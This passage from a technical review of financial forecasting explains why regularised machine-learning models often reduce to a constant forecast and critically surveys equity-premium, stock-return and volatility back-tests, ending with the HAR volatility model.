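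Lasso replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values, $\lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|$. With uncorrelated inputs, it moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the smaller ones to exactly zero. Once $\lambda$ is at least twice the largest value of $|\sum_t x_{jt}(y_t-\bar{y})|$ over all inputs $j$, every coefficient is zero and the forecast is just the intercept, which equals the training mean. This is the likely explanation when a lasso's reported error matches the training mean's to the last digit.

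Setting coefficients to zero works well when a few inputs have large effects and the rest have none. But if the ten predictors above share the 1% signal equally, each true coefficient is only about half its standard error, and a penalty large enough to remove the noise also removes most of the signal. *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* (Shen and Xiu, 2025) shows theoretically that ridge can beat a zero forecast when signals are weak and that lasso cannot. According to Laguerre, the ridge result requires a penalty that does not vanish. An article from Chicago Booth, Shen and Xiu's business school, explains that lasso can drop subtle but valuable inputs or keep the wrong ones. Shen and Xiu's evidence from six economic datasets suggests that weak signals may limit lasso more than having many relevant inputs does.

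### Kernel ridge and support vector regression

Kernel ridge regression forecasts from the similarity between today's inputs and each past observation:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,x_i) = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2).$$

The similarity $K$ is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero with distance, faster for larger $\gamma$. The weights are $\alpha = (K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $K$ is now the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training observations. Random Fourier features, Laguerre's example of random functions, approximate this kernel.

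A very large penalty $\lambda$ shrinks all the weights towards zero, and the forecast goes to zero with them. It goes to the training mean only if the researcher subtracts the mean from the target before fitting and adds it back afterwards. This makes little difference for daily returns, whose mean is close to zero, but a large difference for an interest rate that averages 5%.

The kernel width can flatten the forecast too. If $\gamma$ is so small that every similarity is close to 1, the formula reduces to

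$$f(x) \approx \frac{\sum_i y_i}{n+\lambda} = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\bar{y}.$$

With 1,000 observations and $\lambda = 1$, this forecast is within 0.1% of the training mean. If $\gamma$ is very large, a new observation has almost no similarity to any training observation, so its forecast is near zero. The same model can fit its training data almost perfectly, because each training observation is still similar to itself.

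Adding inputs increases the distance between observations, so with a fixed $\gamma$, Gaussian kernel similarities are more likely to be close to zero. For ten independent inputs with variance one, the average squared distance between two observations is 20. At that distance, the similarity is about two in a billion with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.98 with $\gamma = 0.001$. A flat forecast at either setting may reflect a poor choice of $\gamma$ rather than an absence of signal.

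Support vector regression often uses the same kernel with a different loss. It ignores errors smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and penalises larger ones in proportion to their excess over $\varepsilon$. Under strong regularisation, its forecast becomes a constant, with equal numbers of training outcomes more than $\varepsilon$ above it and more than $\varepsilon$ below it. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, that constant is the median.

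The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can also flatten the forecast on its own. Scikit-learn sets it to 0.1 by default, and daily returns written as fractions, such as 0.012, are rarely that large. A researcher who does not rescale them may get a constant forecast because every training return falls within the tolerance. A constant that differs from the mean by $d$ adds $d^2$ to the expected squared error. The difference can be large for volatility, which has a long upper tail and a mean well above its median.

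### Trees and a worked example

A regression tree divides the training data with a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether last month's return was positive. Its forecast is the average training outcome in the group, or leaf, where the new observation falls. The fitting procedure chooses each question to reduce the squared error on the training data as much as possible. A tree with no questions forecasts the training mean. The average of a leaf with $m$ observations has noise variance $\sigma^2/m$, so forecasts stay near the mean when leaves are large and move towards individual outcomes as leaves shrink.

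In a six-month example, an input takes the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the returns are 2, −1, −1, 5, −2 and 3 per cent. The mean return is 1%. The squared inputs sum to 28, and the products of input and return sum to 7, so the least-squares slope is 7/28 = 0.25. Ridge with $\lambda = 28$ halves the slope to 7/56 = 0.125. Lasso with the same $\lambda$ sets it to zero, as it does for any $\lambda$ of 14 or more. A tree's best single split separates the negative inputs, with an average return of 0%, from the positive inputs, with an average return of 2%. A fully grown tree puts each month in its own leaf.

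Suppose that the input does not help predict returns, that the true mean return is 1%, and that future inputs take the same six values equally often. The last column shows how much each model's error exceeds that of forecasting the true mean.

| Model | Forecast at x = −2 | Forecast at x = 2 | Training MSE | Added test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 1 | 1 | 6.33 | 0 |
| Least squares | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.04 | 0.29 |
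| Ridge, λ = 28 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 6.11 | 0.07 |
| Lasso, λ = 28 | 1 | 1 | 6.33 | 0 |
| Tree with one split | 0 | 2 | 5.33 | 1.00 |
| Tree with six leaves | −1 | −2 | 0 | 6.33 |

The better a model fits these six months, the more error it adds later. The tree with one split does worse than least squares because it compared five possible splits and kept the one with the largest chance difference. The full tree fits perfectly and adds 6.33, so if the noise variance is also 6.33, its total error is twice the mean's. On the same data, support vector regression with a tolerance of 3.5 would forecast 1.5% every month, the midpoint between the lowest and highest returns, because every return is within 3.5 points of it.

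Researchers rarely use single trees for forecasting. A random forest fits each tree to a random resample of the data and averages the trees' forecasts, which cancels much of the noise in individual trees. Gradient boosting usually starts from the training mean and adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors and scaling it down by a learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, one round of boosting with the single-split tree gives a forecast of 1.1% at $x = 2$, compared with 2% for that tree alone. Boosting therefore stays near the mean if the researcher stops it early. In Shen and Xiu's simulations with weak signals, random forests generally did better than boosted trees.

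### Neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Two common precautions keep the forecasts close to a constant. Weight decay shrinks the weights, much as ridge shrinks coefficients, and early stopping ends training when the error on a separate validation set stops improving.

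Early stopping tends to keep forecasts near the mean because networks tend to learn the mean first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer et al., 2024) proves this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data fastest. Their bias terms, which act as intercepts, strengthen the pattern that all examples share, so the outputs first move towards the average outcome. Convolutional networks trained on images also went through this phase before they began to tell the images apart.

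Rubruck and colleagues did not study financial data, but their result suggests that if financial inputs contain almost no usable signal, further training after this phase would mostly fit noise. The validation error would then start to rise, and early stopping would return a network whose forecasts are still close to the mean.

*The Limits of Complexity* (2026), a study of investor flows, attributes the failure of an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, partly to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.8%. It concludes that the best strategy at such a low ratio is to predict the mean. The ratio is the average return, 0.028%, divided by the standard deviation of returns, 3.49%, so it doesn't measure how much of the variation in returns the inputs explain. A perfectly predictable series with an average of zero would have a ratio of zero, so the figure doesn't support the conclusion. The study's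 other explanations, too many parameters for the data and relationships that change over time, are more plausible.

### Andreoletti's theorem and the exchange-rate test

If a price is a martingale, the best forecast over the next $H$ steps repeats the last price, and a flexible model can only add noise to it. Andreoletti measures this noise by comparing two models. The linear model multiplies the last price by a single fitted parameter, $\hat{a}$, and repeats the result. The nearest-neighbour model finds the past window most similar to the current one and uses the prices that followed it as the forecast. This second model is an interpolator, meaning it reproduces its training data exactly.

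Let $\sigma^2$ be the average noise variance per step, so that the noise along the whole path adds up to $H\sigma^2$. The linear model's estimate $\hat{a}$ gets close to 1 as the number of training windows $n$ grows, and its expected error is

$$H\sigma^2 + O\!\left(\frac{H\sigma^2}{n}\right),$$

where the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The nearest neighbour's forecast contains the noise that followed the earlier window. That noise is independent of the new noise, so the two variances add up. The two windows may also end at different prices, which can only increase the error. The expected error is therefore at least

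$$H\sigma^2 + H\sigma^2 = 2H\sigma^2.$$

More data does not lower this bound, because the forecast still copies the noise of a single past window. The fully grown tree in the worked example doubled the error for the same reason.

Andreoletti then tested a neural network against the one-parameter linear model on the euro–dollar exchange rate, sampled every 30 seconds from the end of 2020 to July 2025. The network was PatchTST, a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that reads the series in short segments. Each trading day supplied one window, with 451 past prices as input and the next 30 prices, or 15 minutes, as the target. Of the 1,159 windows, the earliest 811 were used for training and about the last 233 for testing.

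PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times the linear model's, and its error was larger in about 92% of the test windows. These figures come from the paper's displayed equations. The figures in its text are higher, at "nearly three times" and 94%. In preliminary runs, larger networks did even worse relative to the linear model.

The test shows that a Transformer can do much worse than a near-copy of the last price, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. By the formula from the previous section, an ordinary linear regression on 451 useless inputs and 811 observations would have an expected error about 2.3 times the noise variance. A shortage of training windows could therefore produce a ratio like 1.71 even if Transformers had no special weakness. The network also has to reproduce the last price very precisely, since a 15-minute move is a tiny fraction of the price. A small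 mistake in the starting level would raise the error at all 30 steps. A version trained to forecast changes from the last price would help separate this problem from copied noise, but the paper does not report one.

The theory assumes that price changes have no predictable mean, so it cannot be evidence that they have none. Andreoletti defends this assumption partly by pointing out that flexible models rarely beat simple benchmarks out of sample. But estimation error can cause the same failure when a real signal exists, as Chen and colleagues argue. Andreoletti says the conclusions extend to series with a weak predictable component if noise dominates it. That reasonably describes returns over a few minutes or days, though a small signal could still matter to an investor.

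The factor of two is also a worst case. A model that averages the outcomes of $q$ similar past windows copies only $1/q$ of the noise variance. Ignoring differences between the windows, its error is $H\sigma^2(1+1/q)$. With 20 windows, this is 5% above the minimum. Weight decay, early stopping and random forests all do some of this averaging, so a regularised network can be much closer to the best forecast than a nearest-neighbour forecast is.

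The paper's two main claims also need different assumptions. Andreoletti argues that flexible models converge to the flat forecast as data accumulates, assuming that training error approximates true error for every model in the class. A class that contains interpolators violates this assumption, because an interpolator has zero training error but a true error of at least $2H\sigma^2$, however large the sample. So the convergence result cannot apply to the models that produce the factor of two. A real network's forecasts can be flat or noisy, depending on its regularisation and how much data it has.

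### Flat forecasts with more data

Wan and colleagues used far more data, and their network erred in the opposite direction. They trained a small Transformer on about 20,000 hours of data for 1,000 US stocks and tested it on the remaining hours, from late 2022 to early 2026. The network forecast each stock's next hourly return from its returns over the past 96 hours. For each hour, they compared how much the forecasts and the actual returns varied across stocks, and measured the correlation between them.

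With squared error as the loss, the forecasts varied 0.027 times as much as the returns, and the average correlation was 0.046. The ratio that minimises squared error at that correlation is also about 0.046, so these forecasts were somewhat too flat. The formula for R² gives roughly 0.2%, close to the maximum for that correlation. When the researchers replaced returns with changes in trading volume and kept everything else the same, the ratio rose to 0.391 and the correlation to 0.530. The network could evidently produce varied forecasts when the target was more predictable.

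The same pattern appeared in two large pretrained forecasting models, TimesFM and Chronos, on 97 public benchmark tasks. Their forecasts kept about three quarters of the target's variation on the 65 tasks where simple fitted models reached an R² of at least 0.30, but less than 6% on the six tasks where R² was below 0.05. Switching from squared to absolute error would not by itself prevent this loss of variation, because the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean.

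But the flat forecasts also missed information that the inputs contained. When Wan and colleagues trained the same network to maximise the correlation across stocks, the correlation rose from 0.046 to 0.124. The forecasts then varied 25 times as much as actual returns, since correlation does not depend on scale. Training with a loss that combined both aims gave a correlation of 0.126, and the forecasts varied 1.8 times as much as returns. These forecasts ranked the stocks much better than the nearly flat ones, but their squared error was more than three times as large. Shrinking the combined-loss forecasts to the right scale would keep their ranking and, by the same formula, could give an R² of about 1.6% across stocks.

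## Back-tests on stock returns

The best-known comparisons in finance between fitted models and the training mean use forecasts of the equity premium, which is the return on the stock market minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills.

### How the historical average became the benchmark

Attempts to predict stock returns go back at least to 1920, when Dow studied dividend ratios (Welch and Goyal, 2007, *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*). In the 1980s, several papers found that returns tended to be higher after dividends or earnings had been high relative to share prices, and many economists came to think that market returns were predictable. The evidence was mostly in-sample, meaning that researchers fitted a regression to the whole history and checked whether the slope differed from zero. The R² of such a regression compares it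 with the full-sample average return, which no investor could have known at the time.

At each date, Welch and Goyal fitted the regression to the data up to that date and compared its next forecast with the average premium over the same period. The regression would forecast this historical average if its slope were zero, so the comparison measures what the predictor adds. In a working paper with the same title, Goyal and Welch (2004) reported that no variable would have helped an investor beat the average. Campbell and Thompson replied the next year, and the *Review of Financial Studies* published the final versions of both papers in the same issue in 2008. The historical average has been the usual baseline for forecasts of market returns ever since.

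The published tests use annual data from as early as 1872 and end in 2005. The first forecast comes 20 years after each data series begins, and the estimation window then expands one year at a time. The table gives R² in per cent for some of the predictors. The last column covers the same forecasts over the final 30 years only.

| Predictor | In-sample | Out-of-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
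|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 0.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Earnings–price ratio | 1.1 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2 | −1.7 | −29.3 |
| Investment–capital ratio | 6.6 | −1.8 | −18.0 |
| Net share issuance | 8.2 | −5.1 | −8.6 |
| Equity share of new issues | 9.2 | 2.0 | −15.3 |
| All predictors in one regression | 13.8 | −139.0 | – |

The negative numbers in the middle column make the predictors look worse than they were. Welch and Goyal adjust their out-of-sample R² for the number of fitted coefficients, which makes little sense for forecasts of new data, because the forecast errors already reflect any error in estimating those coefficients. With 39 annual forecasts, the adjustment lowers R² by about 2.7 percentage points. The investment–capital ratio had a slightly smaller RMSE than the average, by 0.07 percentage points a year, and the book-to-market ratio's RMSE was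 only 0.01 points larger. Even without the adjustment, 14 of the 16 single predictors did worse than the average. For most of them, the RMSE was larger by a few tenths of a point or less, which is little for a premium with a standard deviation of about 18%.

The regression on all predictors had the best in-sample fit in the table but by far the worst forecasts, with an RMSE 6 points above that of the mean forecast. The $k/n$ rule explains this well enough, since the first forecasts used more than a dozen predictors and about 20 annual observations. The later "virtue of complexity" papers argue that much larger models with heavy shrinkage can avoid this problem. Choosing the combination of predictors with the best past forecasts did not help much and gave an R² of −22.5%.

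Future information can easily get into a test through estimated coefficients. The variable cay, for example, measures consumption relative to wealth and income, using coefficients that the researcher must estimate. Welch and Goyal found that cay had an out-of-sample R² of 16.8% when they estimated these coefficients from the full sample, but −4.3% when they used only the data available at each date.

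Many models that once looked good owed much of their success to the oil-shock recession of 1973–1975. None of the annual models that an investor could have used at the time did well in the three decades after the recession.

### Restricting the regression

Campbell and Thompson also found that many unrestricted regressions forecast badly, but they objected that no sensible investor would have used some of those forecasts. In the early 1930s, for example, share prices were very low relative to earnings, which in theory should predict high returns. But the slope estimated from the data available then had the wrong sign, so the regression forecast a negative premium.

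They therefore imposed two rules. The forecaster uses the historical average if the estimated slope has the opposite sign to the one theory predicts, and replaces a negative forecast premium with zero. In monthly tests that started in 1927 or later, 5 of 12 predictors beat the historical average without these rules and 8 did with them. The R² rose from −0.65% to 0.08% for the dividend–price ratio, from −0.19% to 0.20% for the long-term bond yield, and from 0.34% to 0.50% for net equity issuance. It stayed at 0.46% for the term spread, the gap between long and short interest rates.

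Both rules replace a fitted forecast with a constant, so part of the gain comes from using the model less. When Welch and Goyal applied the second rule to their monthly data, it set the dividend-yield forecast to zero in 54% of months. Of their 18 predictors, three had a positive adjusted R² before the restrictions and eight had one afterwards.

Campbell and Thompson then stopped estimating the slope. In a simple model of a steadily growing market, the expected return equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends, so a one-point rise in the yield raises the forecast by one point. With the slope fixed at one and the intercept at zero, all 11 versions of the valuation ratios beat the historical average in monthly data, with R² values between 0.24% and 0.97%. Unrestricted regressions on the same ratios had R² values between −0.66% and 0.32%. The theory is surely too simple, but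 a fixed coefficient, even a wrong one, can forecast better than an unbiased estimate that fluctuates.

The advantage faded over time. In 1980–2005, the forecasts with fixed coefficients scored between −0.54% and 0.16%, so they were about as accurate as the average. The two papers largely agree about this recent period, but some of their results over the full sample differ sharply. For annual forecasts from the dividend–price ratio, Campbell and Thompson report an R² of +5.5%, compared with −2.1% in Welch and Goyal. The studies begin their tests at different dates, and only Welch and Goyal use logarithms and the adjusted R². Because the result can change sign with such choices, it is not strong evidence for either side.

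### What a monthly R² of 0.5% is worth

A monthly R² of 0.5% sounds too small to matter, but Campbell and Thompson show why it can matter to an investor. Suppose that the excess return on shares is

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \epsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\mu$ is the average premium, $x_t$ is a signal with mean zero and $\epsilon_{t+1}$ is unpredictable. The investor chooses how much to put into shares by weighing expected return against variance, with a risk aversion of $\gamma$. Let $S$ be the Sharpe ratio of the market, its average excess return divided by its standard deviation. An investor who ignores the signal always holds the same share of wealth in stocks and earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$. An investor who observes the signal buys more when it is high and less when it is low, and earns

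$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

When $R^2$ and $S^2$ are small, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio, the difference is about $R^2/\gamma$ and the proportional gain is about $R^2/S^2$. R² should therefore be compared with the squared Sharpe ratio, not with 100%. In their data since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.108, so $S^2$ is about 1.2%. An R² of 0.5% would raise the average excess return by about 43%, or roughly 2 percentage points a year with a risk aversion of three. Because the investor takes more risk to earn it, the gain is worth about half as much by the same model's standard, or 1 point a year.

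A forecast can reach an out-of-sample R² of 0.5% by getting the direction of returns right just 54.4% of the time. This assumes that the forecast contains information only about the direction of the next move, that returns are normally distributed, and that the baseline is zero. Under these assumptions, the formulas in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (2026) give $R^2 = (2/\pi)(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of correct directions.

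The same reasoning sets an upper limit on a believable R². A monthly R² of 5% would raise the average excess return more than fivefold. Campbell and Thompson argue that investors should suspect that such results are spurious, because they would be too profitable to last.

The formula assumes that the investor knows the true relationship, which real investors do not. Campbell and Thompson also calculated the gains from trading on the estimated forecasts for an investor who held between 0% and 150% of wealth in shares. In 1980–2005, using the unrestricted monthly regression on the dividend–price ratio instead of the historical average would have left the investor worse off by the equivalent of 3.7% a year. With fixed coefficients, the smoothed earnings–price ratio gave a gain of 0.5% a year, before trading costs.

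Publication delays can also eliminate a model's gains. In Welch and Goyal's tests, a regression on the components of cay gave an investor a gain worth 0.06% a month, but official statisticians publish those figures one to two months late. With a one-month delay, the gain became a loss of 0.12% a month.

### Buy-and-hold as a harder benchmark

An investor who uses the historical average still trades, because the average and the estimated market variance change as new data arrive, and the best share of wealth to hold in stocks changes with them. Buy-and-hold keeps a constant share in stocks. In *Equity Premium Forecasts Tend to Perform Worse Against a Buy-and-Hold Benchmark*, Löffler (2021) compared the two over every 50-year sample between 1926 and 2020, using the first 20 years for estimation and the next 30 for testing. Buy-and-hold gave the investor higher utility, the risk-adjusted measure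 behind the gains above, in 84% of the samples and a higher Sharpe ratio in 92%. The samples overlap heavily because the test years span only 75 years, so these percentages are based on only two and a half separate 30-year test periods.

The choice of benchmark can decide whether a forecast looks valuable. Löffler repeated a widely cited study by David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou (2010), who forecast quarterly returns from 15 predictors. The regressions on individual predictors did not beat the historical average, but the mean of their 15 forecasts did. Averaging is a form of shrinkage because it reduces each predictor's slope to a fifteenth of its fitted value. Two versions of the combined forecast gave utility gains of 2.39% and 2.64% a year over the historical average, but −0.14% and 0.11% over buy-and-hold.

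A second study, by Rapach, Matthew Ringgenberg and Zhou (2016), predicts returns from the number of shares investors have sold short. Its forecasts beat both benchmarks in Löffler's replication, but the advantage over buy-and-hold was not statistically significant, with p-values above 20%.

Löffler also used the data from this second study to show that a forecast can produce a gain over the historical average without any skill at timing. Adding a constant of at least 0.81 percentage points a month to every historical-average forecast produced a utility gain of 1.39% a year. The biased forecasts kept the investor at the maximum of 150% in shares, which paid off in a period when shares did well, but they contained no new information about when returns would be high. Welch and Goyal noticed the same problem with a risk aversion of three, where some of their predictors gave investors a gain despite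 forecasting returns less accurately than the historical average.

Buy-and-hold is a benchmark for portfolios, so it cannot replace the historical average in a test of squared error. To support a claim that its forecasts would have made investors richer, a study should show that the forecasts beat the historical average on squared error and that a portfolio based on them beats buy-and-hold.

### What happened to newer predictors

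The 2008 papers did not stop the search for predictors. Goyal and Welch, now with Athanasse Zafirov, later re-examined 29 variables from 26 papers published since then, together with 17 older ones. Their samples include the periods in which the original researchers had found each variable to work, which should favour the variables. An early version with data to 2020, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists results for every variable. For the 29 newer ones, counting a variable as successful if it passed in any version tested, the results are:

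| Result | Number of the 29 newer variables |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant in-sample | 9 |
| Positive out-of-sample R² | 9 |
| Significant both in-sample and out-of-sample | 3 |

The three successful variables measure company accruals, company cash flows and consumption growth. Accruals, the part of reported profit that firms have not yet received in cash, did best, with an out-of-sample R² of 16.7% in one version and 12.5% in another. The accruals and cash-flow tests use annual data, so their scores are based on only a few dozen forecasts. Luck could also explain some of the successes. At the 10% level, about three of 29 useless variables would look significant in-sample by chance, though fewer would also pass out of sample.

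Other variables fit past returns well but forecast poorly. One from a 2013 paper by Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt explained 3.8% of the variation in monthly returns in-sample but had an out-of-sample R² of −2.2%. Among the 17 older predictors, the investment–capital ratio did well in quarterly data, with an out-of-sample R² of 2.3%, while cay had one of −11.6%.

The published version, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, adds data to the end of 2021 and reports somewhat better results for the predictors. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant in sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A small number still did reasonably well both in and out of sample. In both versions, a published predictor of the market was more likely to fail than to beat the historical average.

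### Whether poor forecasts disprove predictability

In *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, Cochrane (2008) argues that returns can be predictable even though regressions forecast them badly. If the ratio of dividends to prices varies, it must forecast either returns or dividend growth, because otherwise it would grow or shrink without limit. Cochrane finds that it does not forecast dividend growth, and takes this as evidence that it forecasts returns.

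Cochrane examined what this implies for out-of-sample tests by simulating histories in which the dividend yield truly predicts returns, with a slope of about 0.1 and an annual autocorrelation of 0.94 in the yield. The simulated investor started forecasting in year 20, as in Welch and Goyal's tests. The regression beat the historical average in only about 20% of the histories, and in 32% it did even worse than it had in the real data. With an autocorrelation of 0.99, that 32% rose to 39%.

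The $k/n$ rule seems to contradict these simulations. Cochrane cites an R² of about 5% for annual regressions on the dividend yield. With one predictor and 20 observations, the threshold is also 5%, and it falls as data accumulate. A regression should therefore forecast as well as the constant mean in the first year and better in later years.

The rule fails here because it treats the predictor as unrelated to past surprises in returns. When share prices jump, the return is high and the dividend yield falls. A short sample also makes a persistent series appear to return to its average faster than it does. Together, these effects inflate the estimated slope. Robert Stambaugh's approximation, applied to Cochrane's first simulation with dividend shocks unrelated to shocks in the yield, gives a bias of about $3.7/n$, so after 20 years the average estimated slope would be about 0.28 instead of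 0.10.

A forecast with more than twice the correct slope does worse than the mean because it varies too much. Bias alone keeps the average estimated slope above that limit until there are about 37 years of data, and random estimation error makes the forecast even worse. So Cochrane's argument holds for the dividend yield, but it is weaker for predictors such as interest rates, whose changes, as Campbell and Thompson note, are not strongly correlated with stock returns.

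Welch and Goyal argued against this kind of defence. If estimation error were the whole problem, forecasts should start out poor and improve as the sample grows, but they found good forecasts early and bad ones late. They also argued that only predictors with a significant in-sample slope deserve an out-of-sample test. When they simulated a stable relationship for the book-to-market ratio and kept only the samples with a significant slope, the out-of-sample result was significantly positive in 67% of them. Cochrane's simulations count how often the average forecasts better overall, so they do not explain why the real forecasts got worse. The forecasts could have worsened because the relationship weakened or changed, or because the original finding was partly luck.

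Others have supported Cochrane's point that the test is weak. In the first version of their reply, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2005) showed that a genuine predictor with a stable coefficient is quite likely to forecast poorly for a long period. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* replaces out-of-sample R² with the performance of simple portfolios that follow each predictor's deviation from its mean. By this measure, most of the 46 variables in Goyal, Welch and Zafirov's study would have been useful to investors. In its simulations where returns really are predictable, these portfolios earn positive returns on average while the out-of-sample R² stays negative.

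Cochrane's positive case remains in dispute. Erik Hjalmarsson and Tamás Kiss criticised it in 2021, and Cochrane (2021) replied in *The Dog and the Straw Man*. But Cochrane agrees with Welch and Goyal that regressions on the dividend yield are unlikely to help investors in real time because, he says, their coefficients are so hard to estimate.

### Individual stocks and the zero forecast

Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, used linear models, trees and neural networks to forecast monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US stocks. They measured R² against a forecast of zero, the usual baseline for single stocks, because each stock's historical average is noisy. Their best neural network had an R² of about 0.4%. When they used the historical average as the baseline, the R² of every method rose by roughly 3 percentage points.

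That rise is roughly the size the earlier formulas give for stocks with short histories, and none of it reflects better forecasts. For a stock with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 15%, forecasting zero adds 0.4% to the noise variance, while forecasting the average of 29 past months adds 3.4%. A model with no skill could therefore have an R² of 3% just because it doesn't use the stock's own average as its forecast.

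As with a stock index, a constant forecast equal to the average return can beat a forecast of zero. If the average monthly excess return across all stocks is 0.8%, with a standard deviation of 16%, forecasting 0.8% for every stock in every month would give an R² of about 0.25% against the zero forecast. A model with an R² of 0.4% against zero would have a much smaller lead over this pooled average, which is also much less noisy than each stock's own average. A study of individual stocks should report results against both zero and the pooled average.

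### Pretrained models on five stocks

Recent forecasting models are often pretrained on large collections of time series from many fields. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026) tested six of them, including TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, on daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. They also trained five other neural networks separately on each stock. Each model received 512 past returns and forecast the next 20 trading days. The researchers repeated this from ten starting dates between August 2024 and February 2026 and measured the mean absolute error.

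The pretrained models usually ranked above the networks trained on a single stock. However, the study reports that the pretrained models beat a forecast of zero in only 16 of 60 possible cases, covering six models, five stocks and two definitions of return. The two definitions are almost the same for daily data. A one-sided Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether a difference in average loss could be due to chance, showed a significant improvement only for Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Google. The researchers did not correct these tests for the number of comparisons.

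Moirai's absolute error on Google was 23% below that of the zero forecast, which is hard to believe. If returns and errors are roughly normal, this corresponds to an R² of about 40%, enough for a trader to make large profits quickly. According to the study, out-of-sample R² for daily stock returns is typically below 1%.

The scores for TimesFM and Chronos also seem to come from different days or different calculations. The error of a zero forecast depends only on the stock and the test days, so it should be the same for every model. But for Apple's log returns, the reported errors and gains imply a zero-forecast error of 0.0101 for TimesFM and 0.0121 for Chronos. TimesFM counts as the winner for Apple because it has the lowest error, even though it did worse than the zero forecast and Chronos did slightly better than the zero forecast. This makes the rankings unreliable and the exact count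 of 16 somewhat uncertain.

The models look far more successful against the study's second baseline, which forecasts each day's return with the return five trading days earlier. Against this weekly seasonal forecast, the best model for each stock had an error between 19% and 47% lower. But repeating an old return is a very poor forecast. Suppose that daily returns are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The zero forecast's error is then just the return itself, with an average size of

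$$E|y_t| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The seasonal forecast's error, like that of persistence at long horizons, has twice the variance:

$$E|y_t - y_{t-5}| = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The ratio of the two is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. A constant zero forecast, which uses no data, would therefore have a 29% lower error than the seasonal forecast. Daily returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which tends to lower the ratio further. For the Laplace distribution, a common model with heavier tails, the ratio is 0.67.

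The study's numbers fit this calculation. If both figures cover the same days, dividing a model's error relative to the seasonal forecast by its error relative to the zero forecast gives the zero forecast's error relative to the seasonal forecast.

| Stock | Best model | Error relative to seasonal forecast | Gain over zero forecast | Implied score of zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | TimesFM | 0.63 | −2.9% | 0.61 |
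| Amazon | Moirai | 0.64 | +8.2% | 0.70 |
| Google | Moirai | 0.53 | +22.9% | 0.69 |
| JPMorgan | TimesFM | 0.77 | −4.7% | 0.74 |
| Meta | iTransformer | 0.81 | −4.6% | 0.78 |

The zero forecast's implied scores average 0.70. The best model's error was below the seasonal forecast's by 37% for Apple, 23% for JPMorgan and 19% for Meta, but a constant forecast of zero would have done better for all three.

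## Back-tests on volatility

A constant forecast of daily returns is hard to beat because the best possible forecast hardly varies. But the best forecast of volatility varies a lot, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days and the effect fades slowly. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Kernel Ridge Regression* (LeBaron, 2019) found that the autocorrelation of the Dow Jones index's daily volatility was still positive after 250 trading days, or about a year.

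Statistics in Kilic's Federal Reserve paper *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (2025; August 2026 revision) show how strong this clustering is in the S&P 500. From 1996 to 2025, realised volatility averaged 1.0% a day with a standard deviation of 0.673 points. If days were independent, five-day averages would have a standard deviation of 0.30. The actual figure is 0.608, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77 between two days in the same five-day window. The same calculation for 22-day windows gives 0.64. Both correlations are well above 0.5, the level above which a persistence forecast beats the mean.

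The correlation also falls more slowly than it would under a first-order autoregression. An autoregression that matched the 0.77 would give only about 0.43 for the 22-day windows. A good volatility model therefore has to adjust quickly to yesterday's data while still giving weight to last month's.

### The HAR model

The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009, does this with three averages. Let $y_t$ be today's volatility, $\bar{y}^{(5)}_t$ its average over the latest five trading days and $\bar{y}^{(22)}_t$ its average over the latest 22. Then

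$$y_{t+1} = \alpha + \beta_d\, y_t + \beta_w\, \bar{y}^{(5)}_t + \beta_m\, \bar{y}^{(22)}_t + \epsilon_{t+1}.$$

Researchers usually estimate the four coefficients by least squares. Corsi reasoned that some traders act on daily horizons and others on weekly or monthly ones. The model uses 22 days of history with only three slopes, whether or not these different horizons cause the clustering.

Suppose that the estimates are $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta_d = 0.4$, $\beta_w = 0.3$ and $\beta_m = 0.2$. Today's volatility is 2.0%, the weekly average is 1.5% and the monthly average is 1.2%. The forecast for tomorrow is

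$$0.1 + 0.4(2.0) + 0.3(1.5) + 0.2(1.2) = 1.59\%.$$

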